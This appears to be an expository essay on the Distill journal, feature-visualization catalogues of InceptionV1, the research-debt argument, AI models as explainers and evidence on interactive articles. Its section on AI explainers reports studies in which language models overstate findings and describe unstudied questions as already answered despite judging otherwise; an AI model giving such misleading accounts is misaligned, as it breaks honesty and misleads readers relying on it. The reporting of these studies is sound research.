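# Interactive articles and the Distill journal as a way to publish catalogues of neural network features

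## What Distill was and what a catalogue of network features contains

Distill was a peer-reviewed online journal of machine learning that operated from 2016 to 2021. It published its articles as web pages. Many were interactive articles, in which figures that change when the reader hovers over a diagram or adjusts a setting carry part of the explanation or evidence. They covered many subjects, including optimization and the generation of handwriting. Several of Distill's best-developed articles were inventories of image-recognition networks, with pictures of what hundreds or thousands of small parts inside them respond to. A catalogue-style finding is a result like this, consisting mainly of many described items that readers can inspect, whereas a research result usually comes from testing one hypothesis.

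*Distill* formally launched on 20 March 2017. Its founding editors, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, both worked at Google Brain, an AI research team at Google. On Google's research blog, they described the journal as an independent organization and named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as collaborators (Carter and Olah 2017, *Distill*). They wrote that they started it because no existing venue was dedicated to interactive work, so much of that work did not count as a real academic contribution. OpenAI announced the same day that Andrej Karpathy had joined the steering committee and that Greg Brockman was helping to fund a prize for clear writing about machine learning (Brockman and Karpathy 2017, *Distill*). DeepMind also sponsored the prize, and Mohamed and King (2017, *Distill*) reported that Shakir Mohamed would sit on the committee.

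Y Combinator's announcement was the most ambitious. Its author, Michael Nielsen, was a research fellow at YC Research and another member of the committee. In *Distill*, Nielsen (2017) thought "readers" was too weak a word and wrote of "users", who would change a model, test a hypothesis and see the result immediately. Explanation, code, data and visualization would share one environment. Nielsen presented this as an ideal, and the articles available at launch were more modest explanations of topics such as attention in neural networks and a method for plotting high-dimensional data.

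Distill worked more like a software project than an academic publisher. Under its submission rules, authors wrote in HTML and kept each article in a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. Reviewers and editors worked in that repository's issue tracker, and the journal made the whole record public when the article was published. Every article carried a Creative Commons Attribution licence, so anyone could reuse its text and diagrams with credit. The journal covered only machine learning, but it set no word limits and would consider datasets, tools and even more unusual artifacts alongside research papers and tutorials. These rules left room for a catalogue of several thousand pictures, which would fit badly into an eight-page conference paper.

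Distill published its first articles in September 2016, when it was still running informally, judging by its *Information for Archivists & Librarians*, which numbers issues by month and begins with volume 1, issue 9. By August 2018 it had published 12 papers, reached more than a million unique readers and added an editor from data visualization, Arvind Satyanarayan (Distill, 2018). In March 2020 it opened the Circuits thread, a series of linked short articles on the internal workings of a single network. On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, citing burnout among its volunteer editors and doubts about the journal model, and warned that the break might become indefinite. It has since become so. Papers already under review were exempt. Distill's front page lists two introductions to graph neural networks above the hiatus notice, and the last issue is from September 2021.

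### One neuron and the evidence about it

These inventories centre on InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has around 10,000 neurons, which Distill's Circuits thread editors considered many, but few enough for a group to study one by one.

A neuron is a single unit of the network. It multiplies each output from the neurons in the previous layer by a weight learned in training, then adds up the results. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output, called the neuron's activation, measures how strongly the neuron responds to an image. Layers are the successive stages of the computation. Units in early layers respond to edges and curves, and units in later layers respond to things like wheels and floppy ears. InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in the image, so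 researchers often use "neuron" loosely to mean a channel, which is a grid of copies of one neuron with a single address. The address "mixed4a, unit 143" refers to unit 143 of the layer mixed4a, or 4a for short.

The network contains no description of what unit 143 responds to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes how to find out by generating an image that excites the unit strongly. The procedure starts from random noise. A program feeds the noise to the network and reads off the unit's activation. It then calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, and adjusts the whole image in the direction that raises it. If a(x) is the activation for an image x, each step in its simplest form replaces x with x + η∇a(x), where ∇a(x) collects the effects of all the pixels and η is a small step size. Most of the images in the article took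 2,560 steps.

Adjusting an image to excite a unit, without further constraints, tends to fill it with fine-grained static that looks like nothing a person would recognize. "Feature Visualization" describes two main remedies. The first is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns robust to small movements survive. The second is to adjust the strengths of the waves that add up to the image (its Fourier components) instead of raw pixels, with colours recoded to remove the usual correlations between them. The pictures improved a great deal, but it was unclear whether the second remedy only sped up the search or also changed which image it ended on. A feature visualization therefore depends partly on its maker's settings, which is a good reason to want the code along with the picture.

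For unit 143 the basic procedure gives an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer might reasonably conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. That turns out to be too narrow. The authors next generated several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. For each image they computed a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is the sum, over all positions, of the product of the two activations. G thus records which channels are active together, a rough signature of texture and style. The reward, or diversity term, is

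C = −Σₐ Σ_b≠a cos(Gₐ, G_b),

where a and b range over the images and cos measures how similar two tables are. Raising C pushes the signatures apart while each image still has to excite the unit. Some of the resulting pictures for unit 143 have no eyes, and in one the edges curve upward. What remains common to them is fur.

Dataset examples, which are real images that activate the unit, provide a check on this reading. Most of the examples for unit 143 show fur, but one shows a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. The spoon is better evidence than another dog would be, because it has the texture without the animal.

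Neither dataset examples nor optimized images are enough alone. Dataset examples can show the full range of a unit's responses, including weak ones, but it is hard to separate things that occur together in photographs. Optimization isolates what drives the activation, since everything in the finished image is there because it helped, but it usually produces one extreme case and can miss others. The diversity term, which pushes the optimized images to differ from one another, can also introduce irrelevant details such as stray eyes.

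Fur texture in this example is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. One neuron represents it here, but a network can also represent a feature by a direction, which is a particular combination of activations across many neurons. *Feature Visualization* shows a black-and-white mosaic produced by optimizing an image for the sum of two neurons, one for black-and-white images and one for mosaics.

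### The 2017 appendix

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* is a plain catalogue of nine layers of InceptionV1, from 3a to 5b, which make up most of the network. Readers can click on a layer's name to see a picture for every unit in it, then click on a unit to learn more. The appendix has no overall hypothesis. Each layer has a few sentences of introduction with suggestions of where to look, and the authors' favourite layer is 4c.

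Browsing the layers in order shows roughly how the network builds up its responses. Units in layer 3a respond to small local textures. By 4a, some respond to bookshelves and dog eyes, and by 4b, one detects billiard balls. Layer 4c has units for palm trees and many kinds of wheel, and one that responds only to dogs on leashes. In 4d and 4e, units are specific enough to distinguish one animal's snout or fur from another's.

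The introductions also note where the inventory gets unreliable. From 4d onward, some units react to several unrelated things, and the authors advise readers to check the diverse images and the dataset examples before settling on an interpretation. One unit in 4e responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments, and another responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros. The authors call most of the visualizations in 5b "nonsensical collages".

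Each entry in this catalogue has an address, an optimized picture and further evidence that appears on a click, but most entries have no description. Only 24 units have captions, four in each of six layers, and readers have to interpret the rest themselves. This makes the catalogue quick to explore, and it contains few interpretations that could be wrong. But a researcher who wants to know whether InceptionV1 has a detector for, say, staircases has to look through the pictures to find out.

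### Circuits, and the move from neurons to learned features

Researchers can also use a catalogue of features to study how a network's units work together. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening article of the Circuits thread, used descriptions of individual units to explain the connections between them. It defines a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections that link them in the network. In one example, wheel detectors excite a car detector in layer 4c when they are active in the lower part of its field of view, and window detectors excite it when they are active in the upper part. The weights on these connections are grids of numbers, which become interpretable once somebody knows that the connected units respond to wheels and windows. An error in the catalogue would therefore carry over into the account of the circuit.

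Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are a serious obstacle to cataloguing features. The standard example is unit 55 of layer 4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and noted that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings. They suspected that a network with more features than neurons might spread each feature over many neurons, so that unrelated features share them. They called this superposition.

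In language models the problem looked worse. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small one at the AI company Anthropic and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They gave up on the neuron as the unit of description and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations of the model's 512 neurons as a combination of features:

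x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here x is the list of 512 activations, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. Training penalizes both the error in reconstructing x and the total activity of the features, so that only a few features are active on any given input. The version the authors examined most closely had 4,096 features, eight per neuron, and they published a browsable page of evidence for each feature. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, gave the same reasons, polysemanticity and superposition, for looking beyond single neurons.

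Most interpretability tools still work with learned features or other directions (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*), but the case against neurons has weakened considerably. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, withdrew its central example. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, that ordinary design flaws had muddled its late layers, and that fixing them makes nearly every neuron in the last layer easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*) then studied a modern language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and produced an atlas of its neurons. Their written descriptions of neurons distinguished passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

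*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts how many neurons a model needs on each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 family, the count rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron were understandable on its own, there would still be a great many to read for each token.

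The inventories will be long whichever unit researchers choose. The largest autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 features, for a language model with one layer. Nobody will read such a list from end to end, so readers need to be able to find an entry, understand what its makers think it responds to, check that claim against the evidence, and use the entry in other work. Distill offered reviewed interactive articles for this purpose. Since it stopped, research groups have published series of articles on their own sites and built searchable websites separate from any article. Which of these formats lets a reader understand, check and reuse a large catalogue of network features?

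## Research debt: the argument that explanation is research work

Two days after Distill launched, its founding editors published *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay giving their reasons for wanting such a journal. They compared learning a field to climbing a mountain that each generation of researchers makes taller. They thought much of the difficulty, which people expect and often treat as a rite of passage, was unnecessary because it came from ideas that nobody had gone back to explain or tidy up. They called this backlog research debt, after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts in software that cause trouble later.

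They listed four forms of research debt, reproduced in *Distillation and Pedagogy*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong. Poor exposition means an important idea has no good explanation. An undigested idea is still rough, without the analogies and language that would make it much easier to grasp. Bad abstractions and notation survive because a field gets stuck with the first ones it adopts. For example, physicists call an object with extra electrons negative. Noise is the sheer quantity of published work. A researcher who wants one sentence about what a paper contributes may have to struggle through the whole paper to get it.

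Olah and Carter thought that experts mostly experience research debt as noise, and the noise has since increased. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) analysed papers on the preprint server arXiv and found that yearly output had grown fastest in the artificial intelligence category, where titles and abstracts had also become more alike.

Better writing would fix poor exposition, but a clearly written paper can still use a bad notation. Olah and Carter therefore wanted distillation, the work of reshaping an idea until it is easy to understand, and they wanted other researchers to count it as research. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

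1. The more effort an author puts into explaining an idea, the less effort each reader needs to understand it.
2. The author explains once, while every reader pays the cost of understanding.
3. Researchers put less effort into explaining than would be best for their field.
4. Explaining an idea well often changes the idea, and can take as much skill as discovering it.
5. Distillation is therefore a research contribution and deserves the standing and support that other research gets.

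The essay uses "interpretive labor" to mean the effort that explainers or their audience put into getting an idea across. Research debt is the accumulation of interpretive labor that nobody has done.

### The cost of understanding one another

A side note in the essay expresses the trade-off as a formula. If each of the N members of a group writes one explanation of their work and reads everyone else's, the effort per person grows as a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's work. Putting more effort into explaining lowers b.

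Suppose, for illustration, that an author who spends 20 hours on writing leaves each reader with 5 hours of work, and an author who spends 60 hours leaves each reader with 2. For a researcher with m colleagues to read, the total is 20 + 5m hours if everyone writes hastily and 60 + 2m if everyone writes carefully, so careful writing saves time overall once m exceeds about 13. It raises each researcher's total from 45 hours to 70 when there are 5 colleagues to read, but lowers it from 270 hours to 160 when there are 50.

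An online explanation can have far more readers than any research group has members. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, and the essay notes that saving each of them one second saves about 30 hours in all.

The sum depends on the assumptions that everyone reads everyone else's work in full and that authors choose how to write as if the whole group's effort were their own, but neither assumption holds in a real field.

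Olah and Carter describe specialization as a defence researchers adopt when following all their colleagues takes too much effort. In an invented example, a researcher with 270 hours to spend can keep up with 50 colleagues who write hastily or 105 who write carefully. Better explanation would let a field grow larger before its researchers had to specialize.

But specialization also weakens the case for explaining. In a group of ten, hasty writing takes less total effort, since only nine colleagues have to read it. If each small group writes only for itself, outsiders find it harder to get in, and the groups stay small. A field could remain fragmented even if all its members would be better off following each other's work. The group's calculation mainly omits future readers, such as next year's students.

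Many papers will never have 13 serious readers, so the argument doesn't justify spending an extra 40 hours on each of them, and Olah and Carter didn't ask for that. They considered it natural for a young idea to go through a stage of debt, but complained that researchers usually stop there. It would make sense to wait until it is clear which ideas people need, then distill those. Someone other than the original author could do it, which is part of the case for making distillation a separate role.

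### Why authors don't pay

The assumption about who bears the cost fails more badly. Take one researcher with 50 colleagues and the same invented numbers. The researcher's own total, in hours, depends on what everyone does:

| | Colleagues write hastily | Colleagues write carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher writes hastily | 270 | 120 |
| Researcher writes carefully | 310 | 160 |

Whatever the colleagues do, writing carefully adds 40 hours to this researcher's work and saves time only for other people. If everyone reasons this way, each spends 270 hours instead of 160. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and urging people to write better is unlikely to solve it.

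Olah and Carter thought the main obstacle to distilling ideas was that it wasn't worth the time it took away from getting results. They also considered whether researchers want their work to look difficult, but thought this was not the main factor for most good researchers. They believed many people would like to distill ideas, but an aspiring distiller had no career path, few places to learn and few role models.

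Later writers in other fields reported much the same. Wentworth (2022), in *Call For Distillers*, wrote that many researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as intended, explain their ideas badly. Even for the better writers, writing a good explanation delays the next result. In mathematics, it may also harm their reputation. In the April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis described an unwritten rule that "expository work counts negative", and quoted the mathematician G. H. Hardy on the scorn of "the men who make for the men who explain".

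Keer (2017), in *Research debt, double distilled*, responded to the essay as someone who had finished a physics thesis and left academia. Keer described distillers as people who keep returning to the same material because they want to understand it, and who "tend to disappear quickly" where only new results are rewarded. In the comments, Keer added that once they understood something, it seemed obvious and writing it down became unpleasant. Money wouldn't fix that difficulty, and it suggests that the best time to explain an idea may be while one is still learning it.

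Attempts to create the role have had limited success. Distill did not change academic incentives much. After Wentworth's post, organizers in AI alignment ran distillation contests and a six-week course (*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*, 2022), but a later comment on *Call for Distillers* pointed out that these don't "automatically produce dedicated distillers". Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, thought research debt was still growing and blamed part of the problem on cost, since each Distill article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualization expert. Oderinwale proposed explanatory components that authors could reuse in other publications. If these cut careful writing from 60 hours to 40 in the example above, the time saved by readers would make up for the extra writing time with seven readers instead of 14.

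### Does explaining an idea change it?

Olah and Carter thought that refining an idea takes as much creativity and understanding as other research, and that one textbook author could not do it for every idea in a field. They rejected the suggestion that a field could get the explanations it needs by hiring technical writers. Without the claim about creativity and understanding, their argument would support more explanation but would not show that distillation is a kind of research. That claim is also the hardest part of the argument to test.

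Mathematics offers some support for this argument. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) described how mathematicians gradually restate a published theorem in its natural generality, find "its right proof rather than its first proof", and connect it to neighbouring results. Tao considered this the slowest and most valuable stage of the work. A student who learns the later version learns something different from what the discoverer wrote, and it took mathematicians to produce that version.

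Much useful explanation leaves the idea itself unchanged. A tutorial, for example, can save readers thousands of hours without adding to the idea it explains. Such work deserves credit and perhaps pay, but calling it research seems a stretch. The argument's premise is only that good explanations *often* transform an idea, and neither Tao nor Olah and Carter measured how often. The case for counting distillation as research is strongest when it produces a new concept, a better notation or a simpler proof.

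Olah and Carter also wrote that failing to explain an idea well is often a sign of not understanding it. A clear explanation isn't reliable evidence of understanding, though, because it can make a weak idea persuasive. Tao warned that a proof can be "too slickly written", making easy and difficult steps look equally simple. An apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma in an older paper helps the reader see where the difficulty was. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) raises a related worry about AI-generated proofs that look well written and pass formal checks but give little insight.

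Some experimental evidence suggests that readers can't easily tell the difference. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes a study in which 128 people looked at charts meant to explain the outputs of AI systems. Adding an AI-written explanation raised their ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26. These were self-ratings, so they don't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

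In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training read summaries of medical research, rate their quality and answer comprehension questions about them. The ratings had almost no correlation with the comprehension scores (at most 0.08 in either direction), so readers' opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to whether they had understood it.

### AI models as explainers

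When Olah and Carter wrote their essay, a reader of a badly explained paper had to struggle with it or find a helpful colleague. Today the reader can ask an AI model to explain it. If that makes b very small, authors might reasonably stop worrying about it.

AI does seem to make specialist texts easier to understand for readers outside the field. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini, or both. None had a background in the subject they read about. Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical papers and much smaller for law or computing. This is good evidence of a modest improvement,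 although readers still got more than half the questions wrong. The models were also early by late-2026 standards.

Chan and colleagues compared expert summaries of studies with AI ones. Participants first read three summaries written by experts. For three other studies, they questioned a chatbot, then read a summary that a model had written in light of their questions. Average scores were 9.03 out of 12 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the tailored ones. The expert summaries always came first, and the two kinds differed in length and style, so tailoring may not explain the whole gain. In a separate test, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a profile of the reader. Its summaries then covered more of what readers wanted to know, but the share of its added explanations that passed a check against medical literature fell from 64% to 51%.

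Simplification can also lose precision. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific training in other fields preferred the AI version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But the AI had sometimes made the text easier to understand by replacing exact terms, such as "NP-hard" in computer science, with loose paraphrases.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found a more serious fault. The odds that a summary stated a result too broadly were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for human ones. Those models are now old, but *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) reports a related problem in current ones. Zyskind took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers and kept those papers out of the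 models' searches. When asked for a yes or no, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied. In ordinary answers, it stated this plainly only 8% of the time and usually described earlier work as having mostly answered the question.

Across 22 models, the more capable ones had larger gaps between their judgments and their answers. But the models caught most of their own overstatements when Zyskind had them check each cited paper separately, and building the answer from those checks raised Astra's figure from 8% to 95%. The fault looks fixable, but until someone fixes it in the products people use, a reader who asks a model what a paper contributes may get a clear and misleading answer.

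Whether readers retain much is less certain. Melumad and Yun, in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, found in seven experiments with 10,462 participants that people risked developing shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from ordinary web search. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had AI help with mathematics problems did worse, and gave up more readily, once they had to work alone. This matters a great deal to readers who mean to build on a paper, though hardly at all to those who need only the gist.

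Olah and Carter stressed that research debt is the lack of a *public* digested version of an idea, though individual researchers often have a much better version in their heads. An AI explanation on request is also private, and better models would not automatically change this. A thousand readers may get a thousand explanations of one paper, and none of these corrects the notation for the next reader or gives the field a shared term. Someone could collect, check and publish the best explanations, but that would be a distiller's job.

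AI might do the explaining too. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on AI-generated proofs, quotes Levent Doğan of Munich asking why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems and remain unable to explain them. The essay argues that mathematicians should wait for the explanation before accepting the proof. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) predicts that explaining a formal proof automatically will be much harder than producing one, because explaining requires knowing the audience and the surrounding mathematics. AI could at least make careful writing easier for authors, but there isn't much sign of plainer papers yet. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more elaborate word choices in papers written since ChatGPT appeared, such as "enhance" where "improve" would do.

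For now, AI models reduce the harm from poor exposition and help readers sort through the noise. They have helped less with ideas that nobody has digested, and they can produce more of them. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) describes libraries of computer-checked mathematics that AI agents would maintain. These libraries would grow faster than anyone could read them, and the proposal leaves open what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read.

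### Complete but undigested catalogues

Catalogues of network features have the same problem. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* is complete for the layers it covers, but few of its units have captions. A program made the pictures, so each entry took little effort to produce, and readers have to do most of the interpreting. Everyone who looks for a particular detector must repeat the same search.

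Automatic captions would help with that search. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues' atlas of a language model shows that a program can now describe neurons fairly accurately. But even with a hundred thousand accurate captions, readers would still not know which features belong together or what they do in combination. Somebody has to find the families of features, name them and notice where a pattern recurs. Choosing between neurons and learned features is also part of the work of explanation, because a catalogue based on the wrong unit can be hard to use even if researchers describe every entry carefully.

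Not every entry deserves an essay. If a hypothetical 1,000 readers each opened 50 of the 131,072 features in Bricken and colleagues' largest autoencoder, the average entry would have about 0.4 readers, far fewer than the roughly 13 that justified careful writing in the earlier example. The effort is better spent on what all readers use, such as the overview, the grouping, the search tool and the explanation of what an entry contains. A few entries will justify more, especially those that other researchers rely on to trace circuits.

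The digested version should not replace the raw one either. "Detects the tops of dogs' heads" would have been a clear and memorable caption for unit 143, but it was wrong, and readers could find that out only because the published evidence included more than one picture. Olah and Carter give a reason to add an explanation to evidence like this, but they do not establish that the explanation should be interactive, since a printed guide would serve just as well if readers learned as much from it.

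## Interactive articles: what they add and whether readers benefit

The figures in an interactive article respond to the reader, so they can show results for settings that a printed guide leaves out. The article is still meant to be read, and *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021) describes text interleaved with interactive widgets and a mostly linear narrative that leads the reader through them.

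An interactive article differs from similar formats mainly in its narrative. A static paper may have excellent colour figures, but readers can't interact with them. A software demo is interactive, but it usually leaves users to work out what to try and what the result means. A computational notebook, which shows code cells with the output under each one, suits an analyst who wants to change the code. Readers of an interactive article normally never see the code. A database has no set reading order, and its users need to arrive with a question. In practice, these formats overlap. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, for instance, is close to a database with an introduction.

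Some interactive articles are explorable explanations, which teach by letting the reader change a model or simulation and watch the result. The designer Bret Victor proposed the idea in his 2011 essay "Explorable Explanations". According to *Why Change My Design* (2023), writers replace fixed images and precalculated numbers with small widgets for adjusting the parameters. In an example Conlen gives from Tangle, Victor's code library for such documents, a sentence states how many calories are in some number of snacks, and the total updates when the reader changes that number. *Demonstrating ViviDoc* (2026) traces the ambition behind explorable explanations to Douglas Engelbart's work on augmenting human intellect, the hypertext of the 1960s and PLATO, an early computer system for teaching.

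*Crossing the Chasm* (2026) describes how readers are supposed to learn from an explorable explanation of an algorithm. They tacitly predict what the algorithm will do, move a slider to test the prediction, and revise it if the simulation comes out differently. Readers who move the slider without expecting anything in particular have no prediction to test, so they are only watching an animation.

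### Five affordances

The fullest survey of interactive articles appeared in Distill in 2020. Fred Hohman, Matthew Conlen and Polo Chau examined sixty examples and connected the articles' techniques to research on education, journalism and human-computer interaction. They identified five affordances, a designer's term for the things a medium makes possible. Conlen reprints the survey as a chapter of his dissertation.

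*Connecting people and data* covers techniques that make readers care about numbers. A New York Times graphic on race and income animated the economic outcomes of 10,000 men who grew up in rich families, with one moving mark for each man. The marks reminded readers that each data point represented a person, though a static chart could have shown the same result in less space.

*Making systems playful* means letting readers run a model themselves. In "Parable of the Polygons", readers move shapes that slightly prefer neighbours like themselves, and end up with a segregated town. Other articles let readers adjust a simulated flock of birds or train an image classifier with their own camera.

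*Prompting self-reflection* means asking readers to commit to an answer before they see the correct one. In the New York Times's "You Draw It" charts, for example, readers complete a trend line before seeing the data. The survey cites experiments in which making such predictions improved recall. Showing readers what other people had guessed did not necessarily help further. In the Storybench interview *How interactive, visual storytelling helps readers better retain information*, Hohman called the improvement moderate.

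*Personalizing reading* can be as simple as asking for a reader's birthplace and birth year, then showing how much hotter their home town has become. It also includes letting people go at their own pace, as the interactive textbook *Quantum Country* does by saving each reader's position and repeating questions over time.

*Reducing cognitive load* means sparing readers from taking in everything at once. The main technique is details on demand, which shows an overview first and more information when the reader asks for it.

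These affordances are not equally useful for a catalogue of network features. A list of units has nothing to simulate unless the network itself runs in the page, and few readers have a personal stake in its contents. Prediction could work well, though. Readers could look at the basic optimized image for unit 143 in layer 4c, guess what the unit detects, and then see the spoon that looks like dog fur. Those who had guessed "dogs' heads" would learn more about the unit and see that a single picture can mislead.

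### Details on demand in a large inventory

Wikipedia's link previews are a familiar example of details on demand. When a reader hovers over a link, a small card appears with a picture and the first lines of the linked article, so the reader can check a term without losing their place.

In data visualization the principle comes from Ben Shneiderman's much-quoted rule, "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". *Transformer Explainer* (2024) follows it closely. The tool runs GPT-2, a small language model, in the reader's browser and shows how it processes text to predict the next word. The model has many repeated blocks, each with several attention heads (the parts that move information between words), but the display shows only one block and one head at a time. Clicking a component shows the arithmetic inside it, while the rest of the model stays faintly visible.

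A catalogue needs to offer details on demand because its evidence grows with every entry, whereas an explanation of one idea can usually do without them. Suppose a catalogue gave each of InceptionV1's 10,000 or so neurons one optimized picture and nine photographs. Showing everything on one page would take 100,000 images, and a printed version would run to thousands of pages. With details on demand, the first view needs only one small picture per unit or group of units, and the photographs appear when a reader asks for them.

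Filtering matters just as much, but the 2017 appendix offered little beyond the choice of layer. The overview also has to be informative enough for readers to know where to click. Showing several hundred similar textures gives a newcomer little help with that.

### The momentum article

Distill's editors chose Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) as their example of what the format could do. The article is about an algorithm for training neural networks.

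Training adjusts a network's weights, w, to reduce an error, f(w). Gradient descent takes repeated steps downhill. Momentum adds a short memory of earlier steps:

z ← βz + ∇f(w)

w ← w − αz

Here ∇f(w) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, α is the step size, and β controls how much of the previous movement carries over. Setting β to zero gives ordinary gradient descent. The article opens with sliders for α and β, and moving them changes the path the algorithm takes across the error surface.

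Goh thought the popular explanation of momentum, a heavy ball rolling downhill, was correct but left out too much. Goh instead used a simple bowl-shaped error function, on which the mathematics is exact. The error on this function splits into components that shrink independently. Each component has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how steeply the bowl curves in that component's direction. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the component by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size.

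One figure shows three components, with eigenvalues of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and a slider for the step size. At α = 1, the steepest component disappears in a single step. The middle one loses 10% per step and the flattest only 1%, so after 100 steps the flattest still has 37% of its original size. A larger step shrinks the flattest component faster, but at α = 2 the steepest one stops shrinking, and beyond that it grows. Goh's formula gives about 1.98 as the best compromise, and even then each tenfold reduction in the slowest-shrinking error takes about 115 steps.

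A companion figure adds the slider for β. The best setting for the same three components is about α = 3.31 and β = 0.67, and reducing the error tenfold takes about 12 steps in the long run. The error, which had declined smoothly, now ripples visibly as it falls. At that value of β, the algorithm fails once α reaches 3.34, so the best setting is barely inside the range that works. All of this is in the formulas, but few readers would get a feel for it by reading them.

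Another figure is useful because part of it stays the same however the reader sets the sliders. It shows 25 weights in a chain, all starting at zero, where each weight affects only its neighbours. After k steps, only the first k weights can have moved, which leaves a triangle of zeros that Goh calls a dead zone. The figure makes this limit easy to believe, and the proof that follows extends it to a large family of algorithms that readers can't try with the article's sliders.

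According to Distill's editors, turning a mental picture into a working interface also exposed gaps in Goh's own thinking, and in particular showed that momentum flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways. This can happen because, when momentum makes the components oscillate, each shrinks by a factor of √β per step whatever its eigenvalue, so steep and flat directions improve at the same rate.

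### Figures for explaining and figures for research

Andy Matuschak, who wrote *Quantum Country* with Michael Nielsen, has objected that representations built to communicate are weaker than those built to do research. There is good reason to expect this, since someone explaining an idea already knows the answer and can choose three eigenvalues that show it clearly. People who use a tool every day soon discover what it can't do and have to improve it. A reader who wants to tune a real network can't load it into the figure in Goh's article.

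Those on Distill's side reply that a good explanation is an interface for thinking with an idea, and that authors discover things by making one. Goh's case supports this, but it is one case, and the people reporting it had a stake in it, since Shan Carter, a founding editor, had redesigned many of Goh's widgets. It also concerns what the author gained. An author can learn a great deal from spending months building a figure that is still a poor research tool for everyone else.

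The objection is weaker for catalogues. The researchers who traced circuits in InceptionV1 needed pictures and examples for each unit to do the work, so they could publish much the same material they had been using, with guidance added for outsiders. Few other subjects make it so easy for readers and researchers to look at the same material.

Distill also tried to make it easier for readers to begin their own research by linking some figures to notebooks that reproduced them. The notebooks ran in the browser, so a reader could change the code and start a new experiment within minutes. The editors described a continuous progression from reading to using interactive diagrams and notebooks, and then to running new experiments.

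### Do readers learn more?

Conlen wrote in 2021 that there was "limited empirical evaluation" of whether interactive articles work. Some papers nevertheless treat the benefit to readers as settled. *Demonstrating ViviDoc* states that empirical studies confirm it and cites two works, but one of these is the 2020 survey that Conlen co-wrote, which is not a trial. *Evaluating Interactivity* (2026) cites older classroom studies in science and engineering in which learners gained more from working with dynamic models than from static material. But such a comparison is fair only if both versions have the same content, and Conlen notes that many apparent benefits of animation may have come from differences in content.

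In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) tested a format much closer to Distill's. They randomly assigned 605 adults to one of four topics and one of three conditions. One group used an interactive article made at Google, on a subject such as fairness or bias in datasets. Another read the same explanation as a PDF without the simulations, and a third got no tutorial. Everyone answered questions about realistic cases before and after.

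Zhao and colleagues concluded that the simulations were effective, mainly because scores in the interactive group rose significantly on three of the four topics. On proposing solutions to fairness problems, the interactive group went from 61% to 78%, while the PDF group went from 61% to 65%. On spotting problems with datasets, however, the PDF group improved more, from 37% to 70%, compared with 46% to 65% for the interactive group. A significant gain in one group and a smaller gain in the other don't show that the groups differ, so the direct comparison matters more. After adjusting for earlier scores, the PDF group finished one percentage point below the interactive group, with a standard error of three points. That is compatible with anything from a small disadvantage for interactivity to an advantage of about seven points.

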